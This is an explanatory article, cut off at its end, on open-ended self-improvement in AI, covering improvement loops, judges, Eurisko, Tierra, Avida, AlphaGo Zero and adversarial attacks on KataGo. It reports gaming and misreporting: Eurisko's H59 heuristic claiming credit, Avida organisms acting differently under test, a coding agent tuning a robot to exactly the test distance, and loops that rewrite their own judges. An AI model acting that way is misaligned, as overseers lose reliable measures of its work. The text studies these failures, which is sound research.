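# Open-ended self-improvement in AI systems: the mechanisms tried and how their progress has been measured

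## What open-ended self-improvement means and how an improvement loop works

A self-improving AI system helps make a better version of itself. For example, a Go program may play against a copy of itself and learn from the games. A language model may write its own exercises and train on the results, or rewrite the program that controls it. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that sufficiently capable machines could help design more capable successors. Good was describing a feedback process in technology, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes, and not necessarily a single program working on its own code. Researchers now routinely build small versions of that process, and many of them improve for a while, but it is harder to determine how long they will keep improving and how to measure their improvement.

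### One loop, step by step

An improvement loop is a cycle in which a system produces something, a judge scores it, and the system changes as a result. In a hypothetical example, a small language model practises an arithmetic game in which it must combine a few whole numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target.

1. Set a task. A short program draws the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and the target 29.
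2. Attempt it. The model writes eight answers. Three of them, such as 8 × 3 + 5, come to 29; the rest miss the target or use a number twice.
3. Judge the attempts. Another short program works out each answer and gives it a 1 or a 0.
4. Change the system. A training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside it, often billions of them, that determine its output) so that answers like the three good ones become more probable and answers like the other five less so.
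5. Repeat, with new numbers.

The usual starting point is a base model, a language model that has so far only learned to predict the next word across a very large body of text. It is then trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which means rewards based on answers that can be checked. In the notation of *ReSyn* (2026), the model receives a question Q and produces answers a₁ to a_G, and a verifier V specific to that question returns a reward rᵢ = V(aᵢ), equal to 1 or 0. Because no human grades the answers, the method is restricted to subjects where a program can. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the main ones: mathematics, code with tests, formal proofs, factual questions with a database behind them, and games. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cautions that even in these subjects, such rewards usually capture a narrow notion of quality.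 A program can pass its tests and still be unreadable, for example. When no correct answer is available, some researchers treat the model's most common answer across its own attempts as correct, a variant described in *CPMobius* (2026), though the check then no longer comes from outside the model.

Many training algorithms score each attempt against the average for a group of attempts at the same puzzle, so the model learns nothing from a puzzle that every attempt solves or every attempt fails. As the model improves, it solves more of its puzzles on every attempt, and people or an automated process must supply harder ones for it to keep learning.

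An improvement loop can change parts of a system other than the model's weights. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a model, a harness and an environment. The harness is the code around the model: its instructions, its tools, its memory and the rules for when it tries again. The environment includes the tasks. In the arithmetic game, one could freeze the weights and let the model edit its harness, perhaps by adding a routine that tries every pair of numbers first, and keep the edit if the score goes up. Or one could let the task-writing program move to four numbers once the model solves most puzzles with three. Actual systems change different combinations of these parts. Absolute Zero trains one model both to write coding tasks and to solve them, so its weights and its tasks change together, while the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the weights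 fixed and rewrites the agent's code. In either case the change has to last, so correcting a draft answer doesn't improve the system if nothing from the correction is kept.

### When a loop counts as open-ended

The arithmetic game could run indefinitely, but the model will stop improving once it can solve every puzzle the generator can produce. A definition of open-endedness has to exclude processes that continue without improvement. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a position paper from Google DeepMind (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), gives the definition that researchers now cite most often. The definition involves a system that produces a sequence of outputs, such as games, designs, programs or successive versions of an agent, and an observer who tries to predict the later outputs from the earlier ones. The system is open-ended for that observer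 if its outputs are both novel and learnable.

Both words have exact meanings. In the definitions, ℓ(t, T) is the observer's error in predicting the T-th output after seeing the first t outputs, and E is the expected value.

- Novel: for every t and every T > t there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. An observer who stops learning at any point will always meet something harder to predict further on.
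- Learnable: for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Having seen more of the sequence always makes a given output easier to predict.

Neither novelty nor learnability is enough alone, as Hughes and colleagues illustrate with a television. A television showing random static is learnable, because a viewer soon picks up its statistics, but after that it offers nothing new. If someone keeps switching it to a new, arbitrary kind of noise, each switch surprises the viewer. Earlier channels don't help predict the next one, though, so the sequence is novel but not learnable. A search that rewards only novelty can end up collecting such noise. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (Momennejad and Raileanu, 2026) also discusses this problem.

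The definition includes an observer because prediction error depends on who is predicting. A mouse can learn nothing from a system that designs aircraft, a student of aerospace engineering finds its designs both surprising and instructive, and an alien with vastly more knowledge of flight finds nothing new in them. The system is open-ended only for the student. A system can also stop being open-ended for the same observer. An average Go player may learn from a program for a while, then stop being able to follow it because its play has become too strange to imitate. Calling a system open-ended therefore means little until the observer is specified, after which the claim can be tested objectively.

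Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it meets both conditions up to some time horizon, and infinitely open-ended if it meets them over any time horizon. Evidence from a real system can only support finite open-endedness.

Defining open-endedness by novelty and learnability has some difficulties. The definition requires every additional output to reduce the observer's error, which is so strict that its proposers also offer a weaker version, in which a rise in error only has to be improbable. What counts as "interesting" depends on what the observer chooses to predict. The definition also ignores how a system reaches its outputs. Momennejad and Raileanu would instead define open-endedness by how solutions are produced, requiring a small set of reusable operations and rules for combining them that can generate an unbounded range of solutions. They object that existing systems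 replay whole skills and seldom take them apart. That is a fair point about mechanism, but the definition by novelty and learnability has the advantage that it can be applied without a theory of how the system works internally. In practice, researchers mostly report cruder measures, such as a rating, a success rate or a count of tasks solved.

### Fixed judges, changing judges and recursive improvement

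Every loop has a judge, and it matters a great deal whether the loop can alter it. In the arithmetic game the judge is fixed and external, so 8 × 3 + 5 is still 29 however much the model changes. If the system could also rewrite the checking program, and one rewrite dropped the test for using a number twice, scores would go up at once even though the model had learned nothing.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) draw their main distinction between improvement against a fixed external judge, which tends to converge and which outsiders can evaluate, and loops that also modify their own criteria. They call the second kind "open-ended", but Hughes and colleagues define the word by novelty and learnability, so a system with a fixed judge can also be open-ended in their sense. Chen, Wang and Qu also rank judges from most to least reliable: proof checkers, tests that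 run code, learned judges such as a second language model, and a model's own confidence in its answers. Across the 1,250 papers in their survey, stronger improvement went with more reliable judges, though they present this as a pattern they noticed and not as a measured law.

Letting the judge change can make sense because a fixed test cannot measure further improvement once a system passes all of it, and essays and research ideas have no reliable fixed test. But when the judge changes, scores from different rounds are no longer comparable, and a rising curve may reflect only a more lenient judge. The remedy is to keep an outside reference that the loop cannot change. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. In 14 of them the system changed its own judge, and 8 of those 14 reported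 no such reference.

Self-improvement is recursive only when the improved system is also better at making the next improvement. People often credit systems with this too early. After a week of training, the arithmetic model solves more puzzles, but the algorithm that trains it has not changed, so the improvement is not recursive. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) sets the test as whether a change the system keeps alters how it produces the next one. This is a minimum requirement, since the altered procedure may be no better than the old one. Liu and colleagues use "improver" for whatever proposes, evaluates and applies the changes, and they stress that a stronger agent does not imply a stronger improver.

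One also cannot infer the improver's quality from a curve of results. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give a small counterexample in which a system passes through two states, A and B, with equal scores, but any improver would gain 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B. An observer who sees a gain of 0.1 and later one of 0.8 would conclude that the improver had become eight times better, although it had not changed. Gains can also shrink as a system nears the maximum score, even if its improver is getting better. A swap test separates changes in the improver from changes in the system it starts from. The experimenter gives the earlier and later improvers the same starting system and the same budget, then compares what they produce.

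Of the 26 studies in the sample that claimed a better improver, only 4 ran such a test with matched budgets. One of the clearer results comes from MetaRSI, a system that revises its own policies for updating data, code and model. Liu and colleagues report that, from the same starting point, the revised improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9, and that over five rounds the totals were 26.2 and 20.7. This is evidence of recursive improvement in one setting, but the gain per round fell in both cases, so it doesn't show acceleration.

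### Why a rising training score can mislead

The training reward is the score that drives the loop, such as the 1s and 0s in the arithmetic game. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks used to compare systems. A held-out test is a set of tasks not used to train the system or to choose which version of it to keep. Of the three, the training reward is the easiest to collect and the least informative.

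Luck is one reason a loop can appear to improve when it hasn't. A loop might try 99 changes to itself, none of which makes any difference, and keep a change whenever its score beats the best so far. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that if each score contains independent random error, the loop will accept 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 changes on average, or about four. If the errors also follow a bell curve, it will report a total gain of about 2.5 times the typical error in a single score, even though the true gain is zero. Real loops often score every version on the same tasks, which correlates the errors and can shrink this false gain, but trying more candidates increases it.

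The system may also get better at the training tasks alone. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model that learned to write programs with machine-checked proofs of correctness. Its reward on the training tasks kept rising while its results on held-out tasks fell behind, even though the same strict checker was used throughout.

An improvement loop can also fail because its judge is faulty. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a language model answer school mathematics questions, mark its own answers without seeing the solutions, and train on the marks. The share of answers that the model passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded agreement with the true answers instead, the inflation disappeared and accuracy rose slightly, which indicates that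 the judge caused the problem, not the training method. The gap between answers passed and answers correct was so large partly because Zhou prevented the model from writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. A version that could write out its reasoning got most answers right, and its gap was about nine points.

Evaluators written in ordinary code can also fail. Wang (2026), in *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, ran a 123-round loop in which a coding agent tried to improve the skills of a simulated kitchen robot. Many changes passed their tests, but the robot never completed the target task of putting condiments on the top shelf of a fridge. One test checked whether the robot had come within a set distance of an object, and the agent learned to stop the robot at exactly that distance.

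Self-play and self-written tasks make progress harder to measure, because the opponent or the tasks change along with the system. A program that plays an equal copy of itself wins about as often as it loses, however strong both become, so its win rate can stay flat while it steadily improves. A model that writes its own exercises can raise its success rate by writing easier ones.

A held-out test guards against much of this, provided that nobody uses it to pick the best version (which would make it another selection score) and that its judge does not share the training judge's faults. Chen, Zhu and Zheng counted 60% of the 90 studies as testing on tasks not used for selection. That figure is probably too high, because a language model did most of the classification. In a random sample that a human also classified, it was 45%. Only 22% of the studies ran the whole loop at least twice and tested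 the outcomes independently, so for most published loops we don't know whether a second run would have produced similar results.

Four questions therefore apply to every case from Eurisko to the research agents of 2026. Does the loop change the weights, the tasks, the surrounding code, or some mixture of these? Who or what sets the tasks? What judges the result, and can the loop alter it? How did anyone know whether progress continued? For the arithmetic game, the first three are easy to answer: the weights change, a random generator sets the tasks, and a few lines of fixed code judge the result. To answer the fourth, somebody has to keep some puzzles out of the training and test successive versions of the model on them.

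## Eurisko and Tierra: early programs that changed themselves

Programs that rewrite parts of themselves are much older than language models. In the 1970s Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote AM, which explored elementary mathematics by applying a fixed set of heuristics to some initial concepts. Heuristics are rules of thumb, such as "if an operation has often been useful, try to generalise it". AM produced interesting ideas for a while, then mostly useless ones. Lenat concluded that it lacked heuristics for the new subjects it had reached, so he built Eurisko to discover heuristics as well as concepts.

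### How Eurisko changed its own rules

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program in which every concept is a "unit", a record made up of named slots. The unit for an energy gun in a space war game listed the type of weapon, how well it hit at each range and who had created the unit. It also had a worth score from 0 to 1000, which started at 500 and fell to 100 as simulated battles showed that ships could carry enough armour to make the guns useless. Heuristics were units too, with slots for their conditions, actions and worth, so a heuristic that could modify concepts could also modify other heuristics.

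The program repeatedly picked a topic, took a promising task from that topic's agenda, ran the relevant heuristics on it and recorded the results. Lenat traces one case in which it worked on a heuristic called H12:

1. H12 had succeeded many times, so another heuristic proposed generalising it, and the proposal went onto an agenda.
2. When the task came up, a further heuristic found that H12's first condition joined several tests with AND. It made a new version with OR in place of AND.
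3. The new version passed its first condition much more often, but it turned out to be truly relevant no more often than before.
4. Eurisko deleted the new version and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, such as "never replace AND by OR in a condition". It followed each of them only some of the time and kept records of how they did. Two survived, one of them in altered form.

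The surviving rules changed how Eurisko made later changes, which is the minimum requirement for recursive self-improvement. But such successes were rare. In about 500 hours on mathematics, the program considered a thousand new concepts and rated 200 interesting, and people later confirmed that rating. Eleven of the 200 were valuable new heuristics, but none was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory.

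### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko is best known for winning a war game called Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships and the fleets then fight. The rules fill more than a hundred pages. Lenat typed in 146 units describing the game and a conventional starting fleet of about twenty large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated battles lasting 2 to 30 minutes each, compared winners with losers and turned the differences into design rules, which guided further alterations. The journalist George Johnson noted that every unit at first had Lenat listed as its creator, but a growing share had a heuristic listed instead.

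The resulting fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and covered in small missile launchers. In a typical tournament battle, an opponent with about twenty giant ships sank 15 of Eurisko's ships and lost 5 in the first exchange of fire. After the fourth exchange, the opponent had one ship left and Eurisko had 46. The fleet also included a tiny, agile ship that almost nothing could hit. Eurisko found that design by accident, when a lifeboat was the only survivor of a simulated fleet and round after round of fire missed it.

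Eurisko's fleet won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody on the project had played the game. The organisers then changed the rules to remove the oddities the fleet had relied on, and a very different fleet, fast and unarmoured, won in 1982. The second win is better evidence of learning, because a general rule Eurisko found in 1981, to choose nearly but not quite extreme designs, helped produce a key ship for the 1982 fleet. Lenat was looking forward to a third contest, but according to a LessWrong encyclopedia entry by Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox, the organisers told him they would cancel the competition if he entered again, and he agreed to stay out.

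The wins were an outside check that the program could not alter, but they tested Lenat and Eurisko together. The program ran for 1,300 hours of computing time, and about every 12 hours Lenat reviewed the results, deleting heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%, and said that neither could have won alone. That split is his impression, since he did not compare the fleet design runs with runs in which he left the program alone or switched off the heuristics it had written. The closest thing to a control comes from another task, simulating the evolution of animals. Lenat reports that the simulation hardly progressed with random mutations and progressed quickly when heuristics guided them, but he gives no figures.

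Many of the fleet's strengths came from loopholes in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat readily admitted that little of this applied to real navies, but his aim was to win the tournament, and exploiting loopholes was a real improvement for that purpose.

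### The heuristic that took credit

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, exploited another loophole, one that was of no use to Lenat. Its worth quickly reached 999, and Lenat could not see why until he monitored it closely. Whenever some part of the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Worth depended partly on such credit, so H59's score rose even though it had discovered nothing. This was an early evaluation exploit (also called reward hacking), a way to raise a score without doing better at what the score was meant to measure.

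Lenat found this kind of behaviour hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code and could have altered any safeguard he added there. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. This limited what Eurisko could change about itself, but its attempts to rewrite its own control code had always produced bugs anyway. Designers of modern agents that edit their own code must also decide what the agents cannot change.

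A second fault disappeared without Lenat's help. During one experiment, Eurisko produced a heuristic to delete all machine-written heuristics, on the grounds that they were terrible. This heuristic was itself machine-written, and Eurisko deleted it among the first.

### Why the discoveries ran out

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown explained the problem in terms of the language in which a program stores its ideas, as Lenat had already done in his account of Eurisko. AM stored each mathematical concept as a short piece of code in the programming language Lisp, which suits mathematics so well that small random edits often produced another meaningful concept. For example, replacing "set" with "list" in the definition of a set of sets yields a sensible new concept. As AM built concepts out of other concepts, their definitions grew from a couple of lines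 to half a page, and the same kinds of edits mostly produced junk.

Heuristics were harder to improve by small edits, because their conditions and actions often ran to more than a page of code. Lenat split them into many specialised slots, which cut the average piece from 60 lines to 3, and edits began to produce useful heuristics again. But new kinds of slot had to be added continually, about one for every seven heuristics found. On this account, a program that improves itself by small edits will stop finding improvements unless it also keeps revising the language it is written in.

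Three years later, in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Lenat, writing with Feigenbaum, gave a different explanation. They blamed the small amount of knowledge both programs had started with, and compared the programs to a campfire that goes out because it is too far from the nearest trees. They had expected computing time to be the limit, and had hoped it would be the need for new representations. By then Lenat was working on Cyc, a project to enter a large body of common-sense knowledge by hand.

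These diagnoses could all be partly right, but nobody had run the experiments that would distinguish between them. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich similarly called AM a success for its novel behaviour but a "methodological failure" because no follow-up studies had established why it succeeded and failed. Graeme Ritchie and F. K. Hanna, in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), had gone further, arguing that Lenat's published descriptions of AM did not match how the program worked. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, wrote that AM's apparent promise "was not borne out", although he credited Lenat with trying to explain its problems when most AI researchers moved on. Haase also reimplemented Eurisko as a program called Cyrano, which started from operations on sets and arrived at the concept of number.

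For decades hardly anyone could examine Eurisko, because Lenat did not share the code and later said he had kept no copy. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* describes how a programmer using the name White_Flame searched for AM's old file names in November 2023, a few months after Lenat's death, and found both programs in a public archive of Stanford's computers. Another programmer, seveno4, has since published *EURISKO*, a version that runs on a revived Lisp system, with instructions but no results. Readers must therefore still rely on Lenat's account of how the fleets that won the tournaments came about.

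### Tierra: evolution without a score

Eurisko needed a score to decide which of its changes to keep. The ecologist Thomas Ray used no score in Tierra, which he described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). Tierra is a simulated computer whose memory fills with small programs that copy themselves. Ray wrote the first program by hand, in 80 instructions. It only measured its own length, claimed a free block of memory, copied itself there and started the copy running.

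Each program gets a share of processor time in turn. When memory fills up, a routine called the reaper deletes programs, generally the oldest first, though those that make errors go sooner. Instructions change at random, both in memory and during copying. Ray specified no task or target, so a program's success depends only on how many copies it makes before the reaper deletes it.

Shorter programs soon appeared, since they take less time to copy. Some were only 45 instructions long and had lost the copying routine. These parasites used their neighbours' copying routines instead. They could do this because a program in Tierra finds its next step by searching nearby memory for a matching pattern of instructions, and it may run code that belongs to a neighbour. The parasites could not reproduce without hosts, and their numbers fell when they became too common. New hosts evolved that the parasites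 could not use. Others, which Ray called hyper-parasites, diverted a parasite's processor time to copying themselves. Later, programs appeared that could reproduce only in groups, along with cheats that exploited the groups.

Ray designed none of these relationships; they emerged among the descendants of a single ancestor. But new ones became rarer. Over longer runs the programs became shorter and quicker, down to self-copiers of 22 instructions, and later changes were mostly variations on existing strategies. This is probably because a Tierran program has little to adapt to except other short programs, and extra code puts it at a disadvantage by taking longer to copy. Random mutation keeps producing new sequences even when evolution slows, so counting them can't reveal the slowdown.

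### Measuring whether evolution continues

Mark Bedau, Emile Snyder and Norman Packard proposed a better measure in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (1998). They count how long each component of an evolving system persists, on the reasoning that a useful component tends to last. A component might be a type of program or, in the fossil record, a family of species. Its activity goes up by one at every step at which it is present:

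aᵢ(t) = Δᵢ(1) + Δᵢ(2) + … + Δᵢ(t), where Δᵢ is 1 if component i is present at that step and 0 if it is absent.

Diversity, D(t), is the number of components present at step t. Two averages follow from it, each taken over the components still present:

- Mean cumulative activity: Ā(t) = (1/D(t)) × the sum of all aᵢ(t).
- New activity: A_new(t) = (1/D(t)) × the sum of those aᵢ(t) that lie between two limits, a₀ and a₁.

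The lower limit excludes components that may have lasted only by luck, and the upper limit excludes old ones. For example, suppose both limits are 2, so only components with an activity of exactly 2 count as new. Types p and q are present at step 1, r joins them at step 2, and q dies out and s appears at step 3.

| Step | Types present, with activity | Diversity | Mean cumulative activity | New activity |
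|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p 1, q 1 | 2 | 2/2 = 1 | 0 |
| 2 | p 2, q 2, r 1 | 3 | 5/3 ≈ 1.67 | (2 + 2)/3 ≈ 1.33 |
| 3 | p 3, r 2, s 1 | 3 | 6/3 = 2 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 |

Type s is new at step 3 but adds nothing to new activity because it has not yet lasted. To decide how long a type must last, the researchers run a "neutral shadow", a copy of the system with the same birth and death rates in which chance alone determines which individuals reproduce and die. If types last longer than they do in the shadow, that suggests selection is at work.

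Bedau, Snyder and Packard sorted systems into three classes. In the first, no component persists longer than chance would explain. In the second, useful new components keep arriving, but diversity and mean activity stay within bounds. In the third, useful new components also keep arriving, and diversity or mean activity keeps growing. Echo, John Holland's simulation of agents that fight, trade and mate, fell into the second class, and the fossil record of roughly the past 540 million years fell into the third. In 1997, the same researchers and a colleague had found the same contrast between the fossil record and two other simulations, one of them a population of self-copying programs much like Tierra's.

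The contrast fits what Ray saw, but the evidence from life on Earth is less secure. Nobody can run a neutral shadow of the biosphere, and newer rocks preserve more fossils, which could account for part of the rise. In 2001 Alastair Channon reported that Geb, a simulated world of competing agents controlled by neural networks, also met the test's criteria for the third class, though few people would call Geb as inventive as the biosphere. The statistics measure whether new components keep arriving and lasting, which can happen without the components becoming more complex or more interesting to an observer.

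### Avida: organisms that behaved differently under test

Avida, a successor to Tierra from the early 1990s, gives self-copying programs extra processor time for completing simple logical tasks, which lets them copy themselves faster. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a fact-checked collection of anecdotes by Joel Lehman and many other researchers, includes one from Avida co-creator Charles Ofria. To study how organisms come to withstand harmful mutations, Ofria needed to stop them from evolving faster reproduction. He had the system pause at every mutation, measure the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and delete the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

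Copying speeds in the main population stayed level for a while, then began to rise. Ofria eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then reproduced quickly in the main population. This behavior could evolve without any organism understanding the test, because deleting every mutant that was fast under test left only those that were slow there.

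Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs like those in the main population, which helped but did not solve the problem. Some organisms began to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time, depending on the random numbers they received. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow in the test, and could still gain speed from the task afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test and instead tracking copying speeds along each line of descent in the main population, removing any organism that would have been faster than its ancestors.

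## AlphaGo Zero and KataGo: self-play in Go

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind announced in October 2017, trained for weeks with no human help, whereas Lenat reviewed Eurisko's fleets about twice a day. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. An earlier DeepMind program, AlphaGo Lee, first learned to predict the moves in human games, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by 4 games to 1. AlphaGo Zero started from random play, with only the rules.

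### How AlphaGo Zero trained itself

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop with five steps.

1. Suggest and predict. A neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability p for each possible move. It also outputs v, a prediction of the result for the player about to move, from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win).
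2. Search. Before each move, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search runs 1,600 simulations. Each follows the moves with the highest Q + U until it reaches a position that is new to the search, and the network then evaluates that position. Q is the average of the evaluations found so far beyond a given move. U is a bonus equal to c × p × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move), where c is a constant, so it favours moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried.
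3. Play. Early in the game, the program picks moves in proportion to how often the search visited them. After 30 moves it always plays the most visited one.
4. Judge. When the game ends, the program scores the board. Every position in the game gets a label z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
5. Train. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c′‖θ‖². The squared term shrinks as the predictions approach the real results. The sum shrinks as the network's move probabilities approach π, the search's probabilities. The remaining term discourages very large weights.

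Suppose the network gives an early move a probability of 10%, but the search rates the positions after it highly and spends 1,000 of its 1,600 simulations there. The training target for that move is then 1,000/1,600, or 62.5%. After training, the network gives the move a higher probability, so the next search can look further ahead. Because the search produces better answers than the network alone, the program can learn from them without human examples.

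Self-play also supplies a curriculum. The arithmetic model described earlier needed someone to write harder puzzles as it improved, but AlphaGo Zero always had an opponent of its own strength. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero* that the games get better as the player does, and better games train a stronger player. After 3 hours the program focused on capturing stones, like a human beginner. By 19 hours its games showed the basics of territory and of keeping groups alive, and by 70 hours they involved several linked battles. Unlike human players, who learn about ladders (long zigzag chases) in their first lessons, it learned them much later in its training.

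The rules of Go provide a reliable reward for self-play because a short program can score any final board consistently, and nothing the network learns can change the scoring. Human players usually agree on which stones are dead, so the researchers trained with the Tromp-Taylor rules, which give an exact score wherever play stops. The reward always identifies the winner correctly, but it covers only the game that was played, so a bad move still earns +1 if the opponent fails to punish it.

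### The replacement test and the matches

After every 1,000 training steps, the latest network played 400 games against the best version so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. Whichever network was kept then generated the next 25,000 games of self-play. If games are independent, an equally strong network would pass this test by luck about 2% of the time, so the margin screens out most networks that are no stronger.

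The researchers also tested the program against programs that were not part of its self-play training. The first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. The program overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had played Lee Sedol, after 36 hours. At the end of the run, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0 under the conditions of the Seoul match. A second run with a larger network lasted about 40 days and produced 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. Master had learned partly from human games and had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

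Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network to imitate human players. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the self-taught network did (54% against 49%), but the self-taught program was the stronger player within 24 hours of training. Measuring progress by agreement with experts would therefore have ranked the weaker player higher.

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2018) extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. In Go, it won 60 of 100 games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) cite this result in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

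### What an Elo rating measures

The usual way to track progress in Go programs is the Elo rating, which gives each player a single number, R. The difference between two players' numbers predicts how often one will beat the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A program chooses the ratings whose predictions best match a set of game results. Players with equal ratings each have a predicted 50% chance of winning. A 200-point lead raises that chance to about 76%, and a 400-point lead raises it to about 91%.

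In a tournament with 5 seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero earned a rating of 5,185 and AlphaGo Master 4,858. Under the Elo formula, that 327-point gap gives AlphaGo Zero an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−327/400)), or about 87%. AlphaGo Zero won 89 games in a 100-game match against AlphaGo Master with two hours per player. Search added 2,130 points to AlphaGo Zero's tournament rating, since the same network rated 3,055 without it.

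The formula worked well here, but it assumes that one number captures a player's strength against every opponent. That assumption can fail if a program misplays a certain kind of position that hardly ever arises. Suppose each new version inherits this weakness but otherwise plays a little better, and beats the version before it 55% of the time. Each replacement then adds about 35 points, so after 20 of them the rating has risen by about 700, and the formula predicts that the newest version will beat the oldest 98% of the time. That prediction may well be correct, but an outsider who knows how to bring about the position could beat the newest version as easily as the oldest, and games between versions would not reveal this.

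Silver and colleagues included the results of the human matches when fitting their rating scale, because the ratings would otherwise be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". This makes the rating of 5,185 meaningful relative to human players, but it can't reveal a weakness that those players never found.

In practice, self-play training explores only positions that the current player tends to reach, so even a strong program can have serious blind spots. If it never tries an attack, it gets no practice in defending against it. There were two reasons to expect otherwise. Mathematicians have proved that idealised forms of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Go is also adversarial, so a program that plays itself millions of times should find its easiest weaknesses and train them away.

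### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues tested this on KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu released in 2019. KataGo learns by the same kind of self-play as AlphaZero, with changes that make training much more efficient, and it was the strongest Go program available to the public. Its developers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined before each move. The researchers estimated that the 2022 network played like a weak professional without search and was superhuman above 128 visits.

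The attacker could only make legal moves. During training it could also run KataGo's network on any position, but it could not read the weights. The researchers began with a randomly initialised network and used nearly the same training loop as KataGo, with three changes:

- The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo, and learned only from its own moves.
- Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Ordinary self-play search assumes that the opponent plays as the searcher would.
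- It began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones once it was winning often enough. Later stages gave KataGo more search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

The first successful attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, after using 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's own training. It steered games into positions where KataGo passed too early, so that the game ended with KataGo behind under Tromp-Taylor scoring. This was a real failure under the rules KataGo had trained on, but it depended on a detail of computer scoring that human players would settle by agreement. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

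The researchers trained a new attacker against the repaired program. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. Against the original program, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits. More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Training the attacker used 14% as much computing as training KataGo, and a version trained with about half that amount was nearly as effective.

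This attacker plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs, but its win rate against KataGo implies an Elo rating more than 1,200 points above the best human player's. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo at 512 visits was over 600 points above the best human, and the attacker's 97.3% win rate against an even stronger setting of KataGo adds about 620 points. No set of Elo ratings fits these results, because the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best humans, and even amateurs beat the attacker.

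### The position KataGo misjudged

The attack works by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones. The attacker places a small group, KataGo surrounds it, and the attacker then surrounds the ring, putting it in danger of capture. A competent human would connect the ring to safety or capture the stones inside it. KataGo typically plays elsewhere, predicting a chance of winning above 99%. That prediction often drops sharply only one move before the ring is captured, when it is too late to save it.

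Wu suggested that the network uses local patterns of stones to judge whether a group is safe, and that this method fails when a large group forms a ring. Wang and colleagues compared a ring position with a nearly identical one in which a single changed stone broke the ring. Activity inside the network was similar up to its 25th layer, then differed sharply in a few channels of the 26th. Later training on ring positions changed the same channels. This is some evidence of where the error arises, but it doesn't explain how the network came to judge rings so badly.

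People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, playing without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo account on a public Go server. Pelrine even won after giving KataGo nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a professional would beat almost any opponent. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, another program trained by self-play, and other players have since used ring attacks against several more. The trained attacker won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, probably because its search predicted KataGo's replies rather than Leela Zero's. The general problem is not limited to KataGo, since an earlier team used a similar method to win 65% of games against a copy of AlphaZero that searched 800 positions per move.

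### What later defences repaired

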